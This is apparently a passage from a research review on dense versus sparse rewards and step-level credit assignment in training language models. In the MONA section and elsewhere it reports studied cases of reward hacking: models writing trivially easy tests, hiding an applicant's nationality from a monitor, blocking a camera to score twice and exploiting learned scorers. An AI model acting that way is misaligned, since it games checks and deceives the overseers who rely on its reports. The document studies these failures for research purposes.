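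Other methods use the outcome reward to decide whether to encourage or discourage a rollout, and use the teacher only to decide which tokens matter most. Nguyen and colleagues describe two of them, RLSD and SC-GRPO. Suppose a successful rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and contains the useful "wait" from before, which the privileged teacher scores at −2.5. Averaging the two numbers gives about −0.4, which discourages the word. If the teacher instead supplies a weight of 0.5, the credit is 0.5 × 1.73 ≈ +0.87, which still encourages the word, but less than the full advantage would.

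Keeping an outcome reward in the mixture isn't enough to prevent failure. Three of the five failed training methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested added teacher scores to the outcome-based credit. Hübotter and colleagues found that mixing SDPO with GRPO helped a very small model but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on stronger ones, though they measured this on problems the models had practised. Using the teacher only to weight tokens preserves the direction of the credit, but bad weights can still concentrate it on unimportant tokens.

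It's also unclear how much these failures apply to the largest models. The models in these studies had at most about 20 billion parameters, and Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO increased with model size. But Adhinarta and colleagues included a 14-billion-parameter model and still found no improvement on new coding problems.

### The likeness to specific feedback in people

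SDPO led early but produced a narrower range of solutions and did worse on new problems. Goodman and Wood expected a similar pattern from specific feedback in the simulated factory. There is stronger evidence that SDPO caused an overall loss than that specific feedback did so for their trainees, who may have learned different things without learning less.

The causes differ, however. Precise advice gives trainees less reason to explore, but they can start exploring again when the advice stops. Self-distillation makes exploratory words less likely, and this lasts until further training changes the model. The guidance hypothesis doesn't fit well either, because the student model practises without the solution throughout and so loses no help when training ends.

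A closer comparison would be a pupil whose tutor marks their work with the answer key open and crosses out every "let me check". Unlike the model, the pupil could decide that the tutor was being impatient and keep checking.

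## What accurate credit for each step adds, and what it costs

Privileged teachers often failed because their scores didn't track how each token changed the student's chance of success. Engineers can measure that change directly by having the student finish the same solution many times from different points. The resulting credit is roughly right but takes a lot of compute.

### Measuring the value of a step

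This method is called Monte-Carlo estimation because it relies on repeated random sampling. Software cuts a solution into segments. Each segment's credit is the share of correct continuations sampled from its end, minus the share sampled from its start.

Take the failed solution to the coat problem, with four continuations from each cut. The true chances of success after the three sound steps were 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. In a slightly unlucky sample, three, two and four of the continuations might succeed:

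| Step | True change | Estimated chance, before → after | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount is 10 | +0.15 | 0.25 → 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Price is 30 | +0.30 | 0.75 → 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Tax is 3 | +0.20 | 0.50 → 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Total is 34 | −0.90 | 1.00 → 0 | −1.00 |

The method finds the mistake but also penalizes a sound step. With k continuations and a true chance p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). For the second step, the standard error of the estimated change is about 0.34, larger than the true change of 0.30. This step would get negative credit about one time in ten.

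In real training, the noise mattered less. Singh and colleagues used five cuts and four continuations per cut. Their estimates of the chance of success were typically off by about 0.10, while the true chances varied between cuts with a standard deviation of about 0.28. At many cuts the solution was probably almost certain to succeed or fail, so the continuations agreed. Errors also tend to cancel when an update combines many segments, and sampling noise in the continuations contributed only about 4% of the update's average squared size.

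The extra computation is a bigger problem. Each solution needs 20 continuations, each about half a solution long on average, so scoring a solution takes about ten times as many tokens as writing it. Scoring therefore uses about ten-elevenths of all the tokens, or 91%, the same share that Singh and colleagues measured.

### Ahead per update, behind per token

Singh and colleagues compared training methods in 1,668 runs on six small models. They fixed their main comparisons in advance and counted every token each method generated. For their main test of dense rewards, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics.

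After equal numbers of updates, the model trained with Monte-Carlo credit for each step was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with only an outcome reward. But with an equal budget of about 12 million generated tokens, the Monte-Carlo runs made only 50 updates, compared with 584 for the outcome-only runs, and ended 14.3 points less accurate.

Counting tokens exaggerates the cost a little, because computers can generate continuations in large batches and don't have to train on them. At equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points. Using fewer continuations narrowed it, as a repeat of the experiment with twelve new random seeds showed:

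| Continuations per cut | Difference from outcome reward, equal tokens | Difference from outcome reward, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

With a single continuation, the estimated chance can only be 0 or 1, yet this crude version lost the least. The extra precision from more continuations was not worth running them.

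The equal-time comparisons stopped when the Monte-Carlo runs had used up their tokens, which was early in training for the outcome-only runs. In a longer study, Singh and colleagues gave every method as much time as the outcome-only runs needed to use their full budget. Runs with four continuations per cut then scored 3.3 points lower than the outcome-only runs. Runs with one continuation scored 1.1 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version that also trained on the continuations scored 5.2 points lower because the extra updates took so long.

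They also tried a critic, a small model that predicts the chance of success and so needs no continuations. With the same number of tokens, two versions came within a point of the outcome reward, one slightly ahead and one slightly behind. But fitting the critic lengthened training by almost a quarter, and with the same amount of time, both versions were behind, by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

These results may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and in the main test a limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the untrained model's solutions, so part of what the model learned in training was to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. There is also published evidence to the contrary. VinePPO, which uses nine continuations at every reasoning step, outperformed GRPO in its original experiments and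 matched the best accuracy of an older method in as little as a third of the time. Singh and colleagues tested only an adaptation of VinePPO, which trailed the outcome reward by 1.1 points in the longer study.

### Correct credit with too much weight

In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the Monte-Carlo credit relative to the outcome reward. All runs made 32 updates, so differences in compute did not affect the comparison. With a weight of 1 or less, accuracy was within three points of training on the outcome reward alone. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower, and the models were less accurate than before training.

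Singh and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the credit had become wrong as the policy changed. They compared the part of the update that only step credit can produce with a separate estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. In a run where accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, the cosine similarity between the two never dropped below 0.969.

The policy drifted about 30 times as far from the original model as it did with a low weight, by a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, and its choice of words became much more random. A gradient shows only which small change would help at the current policy, so each update can point the right way while the series as a whole carries the policy too far.

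A control that kept the sizes of the credits but shuffled them among the segments of each solution supports this reading. At a weight of 4, where both versions used the same formula, correctly placed credit did 7.4 points worse than shuffled credit. Shuffled credit probably did better because its random effects cancel out over many solutions, while the consistent effects of correctly placed credit add up. So a reward can be accurate and still be unsafe at a high weight, and checking its accuracy doesn't show how high the weight can go.

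The reference direction in this check could share some of the reward's errors, because it also came from continuations with the same segments and length limit. Singh and colleagues consider the result consistent with over-optimization but did not establish the exact cause.

### Is step-by-step supervision necessary in principle?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study the question mathematically, assuming that each step has its own reward and that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. A learner that sees only the totals can often work out the step rewards by comparing attempts. If step A followed by step B earns 2 in total, and A′ followed by B earns 1, then A is worth 1 more than A′.

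They prove that a learner can fit step rewards to the totals in a fixed collection of attempts, and that the resulting error in its estimate of a policy's value is at most about

constant × H^(3/2) × √(C/N)

H is the number of steps and N is the number of attempts. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the policy takes any particular step than the policy that produced the data did. If coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. That is a substantial increase, but far less than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

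The result applies less directly to language models. Comparing attempts works when different attempts pass through the same situation. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, so two solutions with different openings never reach the same situation, and C can become enormous. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for methods that treat each token as a step. The assumption about rewards also matters, because if only the final answer counts, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and revealing those zeros would teach the learner nothing. The useful information is how each step changes the chance of success, which is a different quantity from the step's reward.

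The theorem also covers only previously collected data, whereas a model in reinforcement learning generates its own. For that case, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an efficient method that uses only outcome rewards, under a related condition on coverage. But it also proves that outcome feedback can require exponentially more data than feedback on each step. Theory therefore doesn't settle which kind of reward is better.

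Another result by Jia and colleagues bears on how to use Monte-Carlo estimates. Rewarding changes in a policy's expected success preserves the best policy, as potential-based shaping does, but they prove that rewarding the level of expected success may not. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two first steps:

- After the first option, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next.
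- After the second option, it succeeds only 10% of the time, because it usually overlooks a next step that would guarantee success.

Adding up the levels gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the first route and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for the second, so the learner chooses the first route, which succeeds 60% of the time. The starting chance is 0.35, so adding up the changes instead gives 0.25 for the first route and 0.65 for the second, and the learner chooses the second route, which always works.

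### Problems that no attempt solves

Monte-Carlo credit gives no learning signal on a problem that the policy never solves. Every continuation fails, so the estimated chance of success is zero at every step and doesn't change from one step to the next. The outcome reward gives no signal either, because every advantage in the group is zero.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, instead use a reference solution to assign credit. A language model extracts the solution's intermediate results, or points, such as a lemma in a proof. A second model, the judge, counts how many of these points an attempt has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment's reward is the number of new points. Eight failed attempts can then get different scores, which gives GRPO a training signal.

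An attempt that reaches the final answer gets credit for all the points, even if it took another route. The highest possible total therefore requires a correct answer, and Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. The proof assumes that some policy can solve the problem every time. If none can, the reward can favour a policy that solves the problem less often. For example, if a problem has four points, a policy that always reaches three but never finishes earns 3, while one that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches none averages 2.

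Fu and colleagues also show why long tasks are so hard to learn from outcome rewards. If a policy gets each point right with a probability of 0.8, it solves about 17% of problems with eight points but only 0.5% of those with 24. With 24 points, 96% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. They prove that, as points are added, the useful signal in an update shrinks exponentially relative to the noise with outcome rewards, but slowly at worst with a reward for each point.

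They tested this on artificial word problems with solutions of different lengths, using Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

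On short problems, scoring by segment worked no better than the outcome reward. On 16-step problems, it did much better, and about three quarters of that improvement came from partial credit alone, without assigning credit to segments. On 24-step problems, only the segment scores helped much.

The row for logical correctness shows that dense rewards aren't enough on their own. In that case, a language model also judged each segment, but it rewarded valid reasoning whether or not it led towards the answer. The results were worse than with the outcome reward at every length.

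On real mathematics, training with progressive point matching gave higher accuracy than GRPO on one 2025 contest (37.9% against 35.4%) and lower accuracy on another (53.5% against 56.0%). Its advantage was clearer on problems chosen because the model had failed all 16 attempts at each. Standard outcome rewards did not improve the model on these problems. Progressive point matching did, and it also beat a method that gave the model the beginning of a reference solution.

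Fu and colleagues tested two models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, one trained on these problems with a limit of 4,000 and the other with 8,000. Surprisingly, the model trained with the shorter limit did at least as well. It could never finish during training, so all its reward came from making progress, while the other model learned to guess an answer early and stop.

The method needs a reference solution for every problem and a capable judge. The comparison on word problems used 400 million training tokens for each method, which presumably excludes the tokens the judge processed. It therefore shows that the reward restores learning on hard problems, but doesn't measure the total compute required.

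### Partial credit for the final result

Several other comparisons of "dense" and "sparse" rewards changed only how finely they graded a complete attempt. Every token in an attempt still received the same score, so these experiments test partial credit, not credit assignment.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. The sparse reward required the exact words, while the dense one measured how many letters a model would have to change to match them. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation in about 0.5% of attempts before training, 10% after training with the sparse reward, and nearly 50% after training with the dense one. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward alone. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain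 at least one success, compared with about 25% at a rate of 3.5%.

The same team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single contest problem. It was right 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the outcome reward, and 92.2% after training with a dense reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results. The starting rate was close to Qwen2-7B's on the quotation task, but here training with the outcome reward stalled, so the success rate a model needs at the start varies by task. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the right answer, both rewards left it at 0%, although the dense one restored some of the intermediate steps. These are toy tasks with hand-built rewards, and a model trained and tested on one problem may have learned only that problem. On the quotation task, the dense reward worked less well than the sparse one for a model that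 already knew the words, probably because a near miss earned almost full marks.

For a very small model, partial credit helped even on school arithmetic. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with different mixtures of two rewards, one for the correct answer and one for the share of steps that matched a reference solution:

| Weight on matching steps | Accuracy |
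|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 0% (answer only) | 53.8% |

The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. On a sample of 45 questions, Palandye and colleagues found that the chain of steps was logically sound in 22% of solutions after training on steps alone and in 40% after training on answers alone. The model trained on steps alone also wrote much longer solutions, despite a penalty for excessive length. The study covers one small model and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the dip at 10% may be chance.

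*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to put between two and eight missing paragraphs back in the right order. One reward gave credit for each paragraph in the right place, and the other gave credit only for a perfect order. Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess would almost never earn the second reward, but it would place one paragraph correctly on average. On a later test of understanding long texts, the choice of reward made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, but a version of Qwen2.5-7B did significantly worse with the all-or-nothing reward. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made the Qwen model's training unstable, but they did not test this.

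### When density buys speed

The success rate explains much of the difference between these results. With groups of eight, the share that mix right and wrong attempts, and so can teach the model anything, depends on the policy's chance of success:

| Chance of success | Groups with both right and wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a 25% success rate, the model already learns something from nearly every group, so step credit can only improve updates that work anyway. Spending the same computing time on more updates usually helps more. At a 0.1% success rate, more than 99% of the attempts are wasted, and even rough partial credit can make learning many times faster.

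Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing easier tasks. Singh and colleagues had a model predict its own success and trained it mostly on problems where the predicted chance was near one half. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. The other four models with the same set of problems showed no significant gain. The method used far less compute than Monte-Carlo credit because it required no continuations. The case for using dense rewards to speed up learning is therefore strongest when success is very rare, easier problems don't lead up to the hard ones, and a trustworthy measure of progress is available.

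## When finer supervision helps the intended goal generalize

Faster learning is only useful if the model learns what its designers wanted. An outcome reward can't guarantee this, because several goals may earn the same reward in every training situation. Dense rewards don't solve the problem if they fit all those goals equally well.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it for the test, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent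 keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

An agent that ignores the coin still touches it sometimes. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

To see why more rewards of the same kind wouldn't help, imagine a learner that tries to infer its designers' goal from the rewards it gets. It starts with even odds between "get the coin" and "go right", and updates them by the usual rule:

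new odds = old odds × (chance of this reward if the goal is the coin / chance of it if the goal is going right)

Suppose the designers add a hundred small bonuses for moving right. As long as the coin is at the far right, they would give these bonuses whether the goal was the coin or the right end of the level, so the odds between the two goals stay even. Now suppose the learner plays one level with the coin in the middle, and gets its reward at the coin and nothing at the end. If that result is 20 times as likely when the goal is the coin as when it is the right end, the odds become 20 to 1 in favor of the coin, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

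If "go right" is easier to learn and starts with odds of 10 to 1 in its favour, one such level raises the coin's probability to only 67%. A second level that is equally informative and independent of the first raises it to 98%.

A policy-gradient update has the same limitation, although it doesn't infer anything about designers. Two policies that act identically in every training level earn identical rewards, so the reward can't distinguish them. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect learned substitutes for the intended goal to be simpler than that goal, or denser, meaning that the agent has more frequent chances to pursue them. A bonus for moving right would make "go right" denser still. If the bonus remained after the coin moved, it would reward the agent for running past the coin.

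Agents can also pick up a substitute goal that nobody rewarded. In another of their experiments, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce during training, and when they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests. A bonus for each key would have directly encouraged this.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Training also doesn't have to cover every coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins throughout the level.

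### Choosing levels instead of adding feedback

Designers can't always tell in advance which situations will make the goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find these situations automatically. The method leaves the reward unchanged but changes how often the agent practises each level.

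Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to that corner gets an average reward of 0.99, only 1% below the maximum. Ordinary training may not correct this, because fixing the remaining levels would hardly raise the average. Regret-based training instead looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Here, those are the levels with the cheese somewhere else. If training concentrates on them, the mouse's average reward drops to zero until it learns to look for the cheese.

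Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the best possible on this measure will also do nearly as well as possible at the true goal, whatever mixture of the available levels it is later given. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this if levels where the goals call for different behavior are rare enough.

In two of the three maze tasks, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the corner task, every version of the regret method taught agents the right goal at 1%. The strongest version, which could also edit levels and had access to the best possible reward in each, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

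In practice, the trainer usually has to estimate the best possible reward. In the keys-and-chests task, these estimates were poor, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels it finds, which is where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

Even so, these experiments change how to choose between sparse and dense rewards, because the training situations matter too. The agents learned the intended goal from the same kind of reward as before once training included enough situations in which the wrong goal failed. A dense reward can also help in those situations. When the coin is in the middle of the level, a bonus for getting closer to it gives the learner new information because it differs from a bonus for moving right.

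### Right answers by unintended methods

Language models face an ambiguity like the one between the coin and the right-hand wall. A problem may be meant to test a derivation, but the checker evaluates only the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that replaced the essential step of a problem with a guess, a numerical search or a half-remembered formula.

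Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across eleven models, shortcuts produced between 8% and 44% of the answers counted as correct on the two harder sets. The 44% was for GPT-4.1, which the researchers included as a deliberately weak reference, and the next highest was 29%.

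These figures depend on a panel of language models that agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts experts identified. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions experts considered sound, so it could overstate the problem for models that rarely take shortcuts.

Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on the intended goal. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root and multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is correct, and the method is not a fault if the goal is only to find the factors.

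The researchers also gave models instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. With the strictest version, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost score therefore came from shortcuts. The study shows that an answer checker would reward many solutions that don't use the skill a problem is meant to teach, especially on harder problems. It tested finished models, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards taught them these shortcuts.

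### Reliable checks of every step

Checking the steps as well as the answer can remove some of this ambiguity. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues reported that models trained on step labels were better at verifying solutions than models trained only on outcomes. But when the check is used to train a policy, it must also stay reliable as the policy is optimized against it.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could check steps almost perfectly because they generated the arithmetic word problems themselves. Software built each problem from a graph that recorded every quantity and what it depended on, and could then compare each step of a model's solution with that graph.

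They trained small models on problems with up to 10 operations, continued with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14, and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. The table applies three of their rewards to invented solutions:

| Solution | Answer only | 20% answer, 80% steps | Answer counts only if every step is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of ten steps valid, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
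| Six of ten steps valid, right answer | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Nine of ten steps valid, wrong answer | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

Adding step checks raised accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than any the models had practised. The best mixture was 20/80, and the strict rule in the last column improved accuracy further.

The test required every step to be valid, so it partly measured whether the models had learned to write what the new reward checked for. It doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if only the answers counted. The models also had only 100 million parameters. Each reward in the table is a single number for the whole solution, so the experiment supports checking the steps thoroughly but doesn't test giving each step its own credit.

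Zhang, Neubig and Yue did not compare their checker with a less reliable one. The evidence that reliability matters comes from comparing their result with experiments in which policies exploited learned scorers, and those experiments differed from theirs in many other ways.

### Step scores as a fallback

When a perfect step checker isn't available, engineers can limit the influence of an imperfect one. *VeriGate* uses a learned step scorer only when every attempt at a problem fails the answer check, and otherwise follows GRPO.

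This gives the scorer plenty to do at first. Before training, 45.6% of problems in the MATH training set earned the smaller of two models no reward at all. The table shows that model's accuracy after different kinds of training:

| Training reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checks (GRPO) | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Answer checks (Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias) | 44.4% | 26.6% |
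| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| The same, as a fallback | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| The same, as a fallback (full method) | 41.6% | 27.8% |

With either kind of step score, using the scores only as a fallback worked much better than using them alone. This choice also mattered more than how finely the method assigned credit. Once step scores were only a fallback, giving each step its own credit raised the average by about one point.

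The versions without a fallback also had no answer checks, so these rows don't show whether a fallback is better than adding the two rewards together. Adding them had worked well in most of Cheng and colleagues' runs.

*VeriGate* reports gains of about 20% and 12% for its two models, but these are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gain over GRPO was 3.0 for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. More than two thirds of the small model's gain came from one benchmark, and its gain over the improved version of GRPO was only 1.2 points.

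A separate test used a step scorer that was not used in training. Solutions from the policy trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 on the training scorer and 0.03 on the independent one. With the full method, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14, so that policy exploited the training scorer's peculiarities much less. But accuracy in this comparison was about 1.6% with both methods, so the higher scores from the independent scorer did not correspond to more correct answers.

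The method also has a proof that its credits don't change if the scorer's bias shifts or stretches them all equally. The proof doesn't cover a scorer that adds the same amount to every step, because each credit is a sum over a step and all later ones. Adding 0.1 to every step adds 1.0 to the first credit of a ten-step solution but only 0.2 to that of a two-step solution, so a policy could still benefit from writing more steps.

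### When only valid steps lead to the right answer

An outcome reward can teach sound steps by itself if a learner has no other way to get the outcome right. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* with models that check solutions. Each model read a solution, reasoned about it in writing, marked each step as valid or invalid, and then judged whether the final answer was correct. Training rewarded only the final judgement.

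The models nevertheless became much better at finding the first wrong step. After training on just 3,200 solutions labeled only for outcome, one model's score on ProcessBench, a standard test of this skill, rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and another's rose from 60.3 to 85.2. These gains depended on the models reasoning in writing before giving their labels, since a model that had to label without reasoning first improved by only 0.7 points.

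Fan and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid:

information about steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to errors − uncertainty left once the steps are known

The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the model starts to reason. Suppose that is 1 bit, as for a fair coin toss, and the model's final judgement is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly determines whether the answer is right. If knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. On a looser task, where 0.6 bits remain, the limit falls below zero and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

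The results fit this pattern. The average improvement was only 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where agents use tools. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action even if every action it took was reasonable, so judging the outcome gives less practice in judging steps.

During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had found a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without working out where the error was.

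This is direct evidence about checkers. We can only infer the same conclusion for models that solve problems, although the theory of why it works doesn't depend on who wrote the solution. The finding also gives designers an alternative to finer feedback, which is to choose problems where guessing and searching fail, so that checking the answer indirectly tests the steps.

### Feedback that explains a principle

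In people, the best evidence that more detailed feedback improves transfer comes from explanations. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2013), in *Explanation Feedback Is Better Than Correct Answer Feedback for Promoting Transfer of Learning*, had people read passages and answer questions about them. Some then saw only the correct answer, while others also saw an explanation. On a later test, the two groups did about equally well on the questions they had already answered, but the group with explanations did better on new questions that required applying the same ideas.

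The coin example suggests why. A pupil who learns that a 40-dollar coat costs 30 dollars after a 25% discount could conclude that the rule is "subtract 10" or "subtract a quarter". Both rules give the right answer here, so repeating the problem wouldn't show the pupil which one is correct. An explanation of what a percentage means would, and so would a second problem with an 80-dollar coat, for which the first rule gives 70 dollars and the second gives 60.

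We can only infer that explanations would help models, because the rewards in these experiments are numbers. A step score can mark "subtract 10" as right for this coat, but it can't convey the reason. To teach the principle, engineers have to vary the problems or put an explanation where the model can read it.

### Judging a step before its results are known

Some strategies get a high reward only because an early step sets up a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a training method that removes the incentive for such strategies. They gave a language model programming problems, for which it wrote test cases and then code to pass them. The test cases earned reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well.

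Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every case had the same answer. The code passed these tests but did badly on a separate, thorough set.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step gets credit only for its own reward, so the model gains nothing at the first step from making the second one easier. To keep it from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful each step seems likely to be. The overseer must judge this in advance, without seeing what the step led to. With invented numbers:

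| First step | Its own reward | Later reward for passing | Ordinary total | Overseer's approval | MONA's reward for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Easy tests | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

MONA favors thorough tests over the easy ones that ordinary training favors. Averaged over ten runs of each method, the model trained with MONA scored lower than the one trained ordinarily on the reward that training could measure, but much higher on the thorough tests.

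Farquhar and colleagues found similar results in two other settings. In one, a model reviewed simulated loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes and use it in the decision, but MONA did not. In the other, ordinary training taught a simple grid-world agent to block a camera so that it could score twice.

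This is the most direct evidence here about the intended goal, because the experiments measured the designers' aim separately from the training reward. They also tested the role of foresight by making the approval depend on actual results. The multi-step cheating could then return, even though each step still got credit only for its own reward.

Foresight therefore conflicts with the advice to tie step scores to the outcome. The outcome is a good guide for a mathematics problem with a fixed answer that the model can't influence, and *VeriGate* is right to give it priority over a learned scorer. But it becomes a bad guide when the model can influence the test. More accurate credit doesn't help then, because writing easy tests really does raise the chance of passing, and Monte-Carlo estimates would correctly identify it as a valuable step.

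MONA can't prevent a model from cheating in a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. It also stops the model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

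### Withdrawing help from a model

If help trains a model to rely on it, the help may need to end before training does, just as instructors gradually reduce their feedback to people. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave models hints on mathematics problems only after the first 15% of training, and only when every attempt at a problem had failed. The hints were added to the prompt, starting with the relevant concept, then a plan and finally a concrete step, and they stopped as soon as the model solved the problem. The successful attempt then replaced one of the failures in the group, so GRPO had something to learn from.

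The hints disappear by themselves as the model improves, and all tests took place without them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was as follows:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 45.2% |
| Hints from the start | about 46.2% |
| Delayed, each level of hint given all at once | 47.7% |
| Delayed, concrete steps only | 48.4% |
| Delayed, gradual hints from concept to step | 50.9% |

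Most of the benefit disappeared when hints were given early, which suggests that they replaced practice the model could have managed alone. This resembles the assistance dilemma in teaching. But the results only weakly support the idea that principles matter most. Leaving out the concept hints reduced accuracy to 49.2%, while leaving out the concrete steps reduced it further, to 48.0%.

Three quarters of the improvement over GRPO came from three contests with only 100 problems in total, and Zhang and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, so the differences of one or two points may be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions unlike the training problems, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. But a method that gives models the beginning of a worked solution also reached 37.3%, so giving as little help as possible may not explain the gain.

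The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of withdrawing hints. It varied when hints began and how much they revealed, but it didn't compare withdrawing the hints with continuing them once the model could succeed without them.

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, did vary withdrawal, in robotics and navigation tasks, and found that it worked badly. Their main proposal, which they compare to the way toddlers learn, runs in the other direction. An agent first explores with a reward only for reaching the goal, and later gets an additional reward for getting closer. They also tried the reverse order, removing the dense reward partway through. Both switches took place after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training, and the table gives the best of the three timings:

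| Task | Goal reward only | Dense throughout | Dense reward added | Dense reward removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Moon lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

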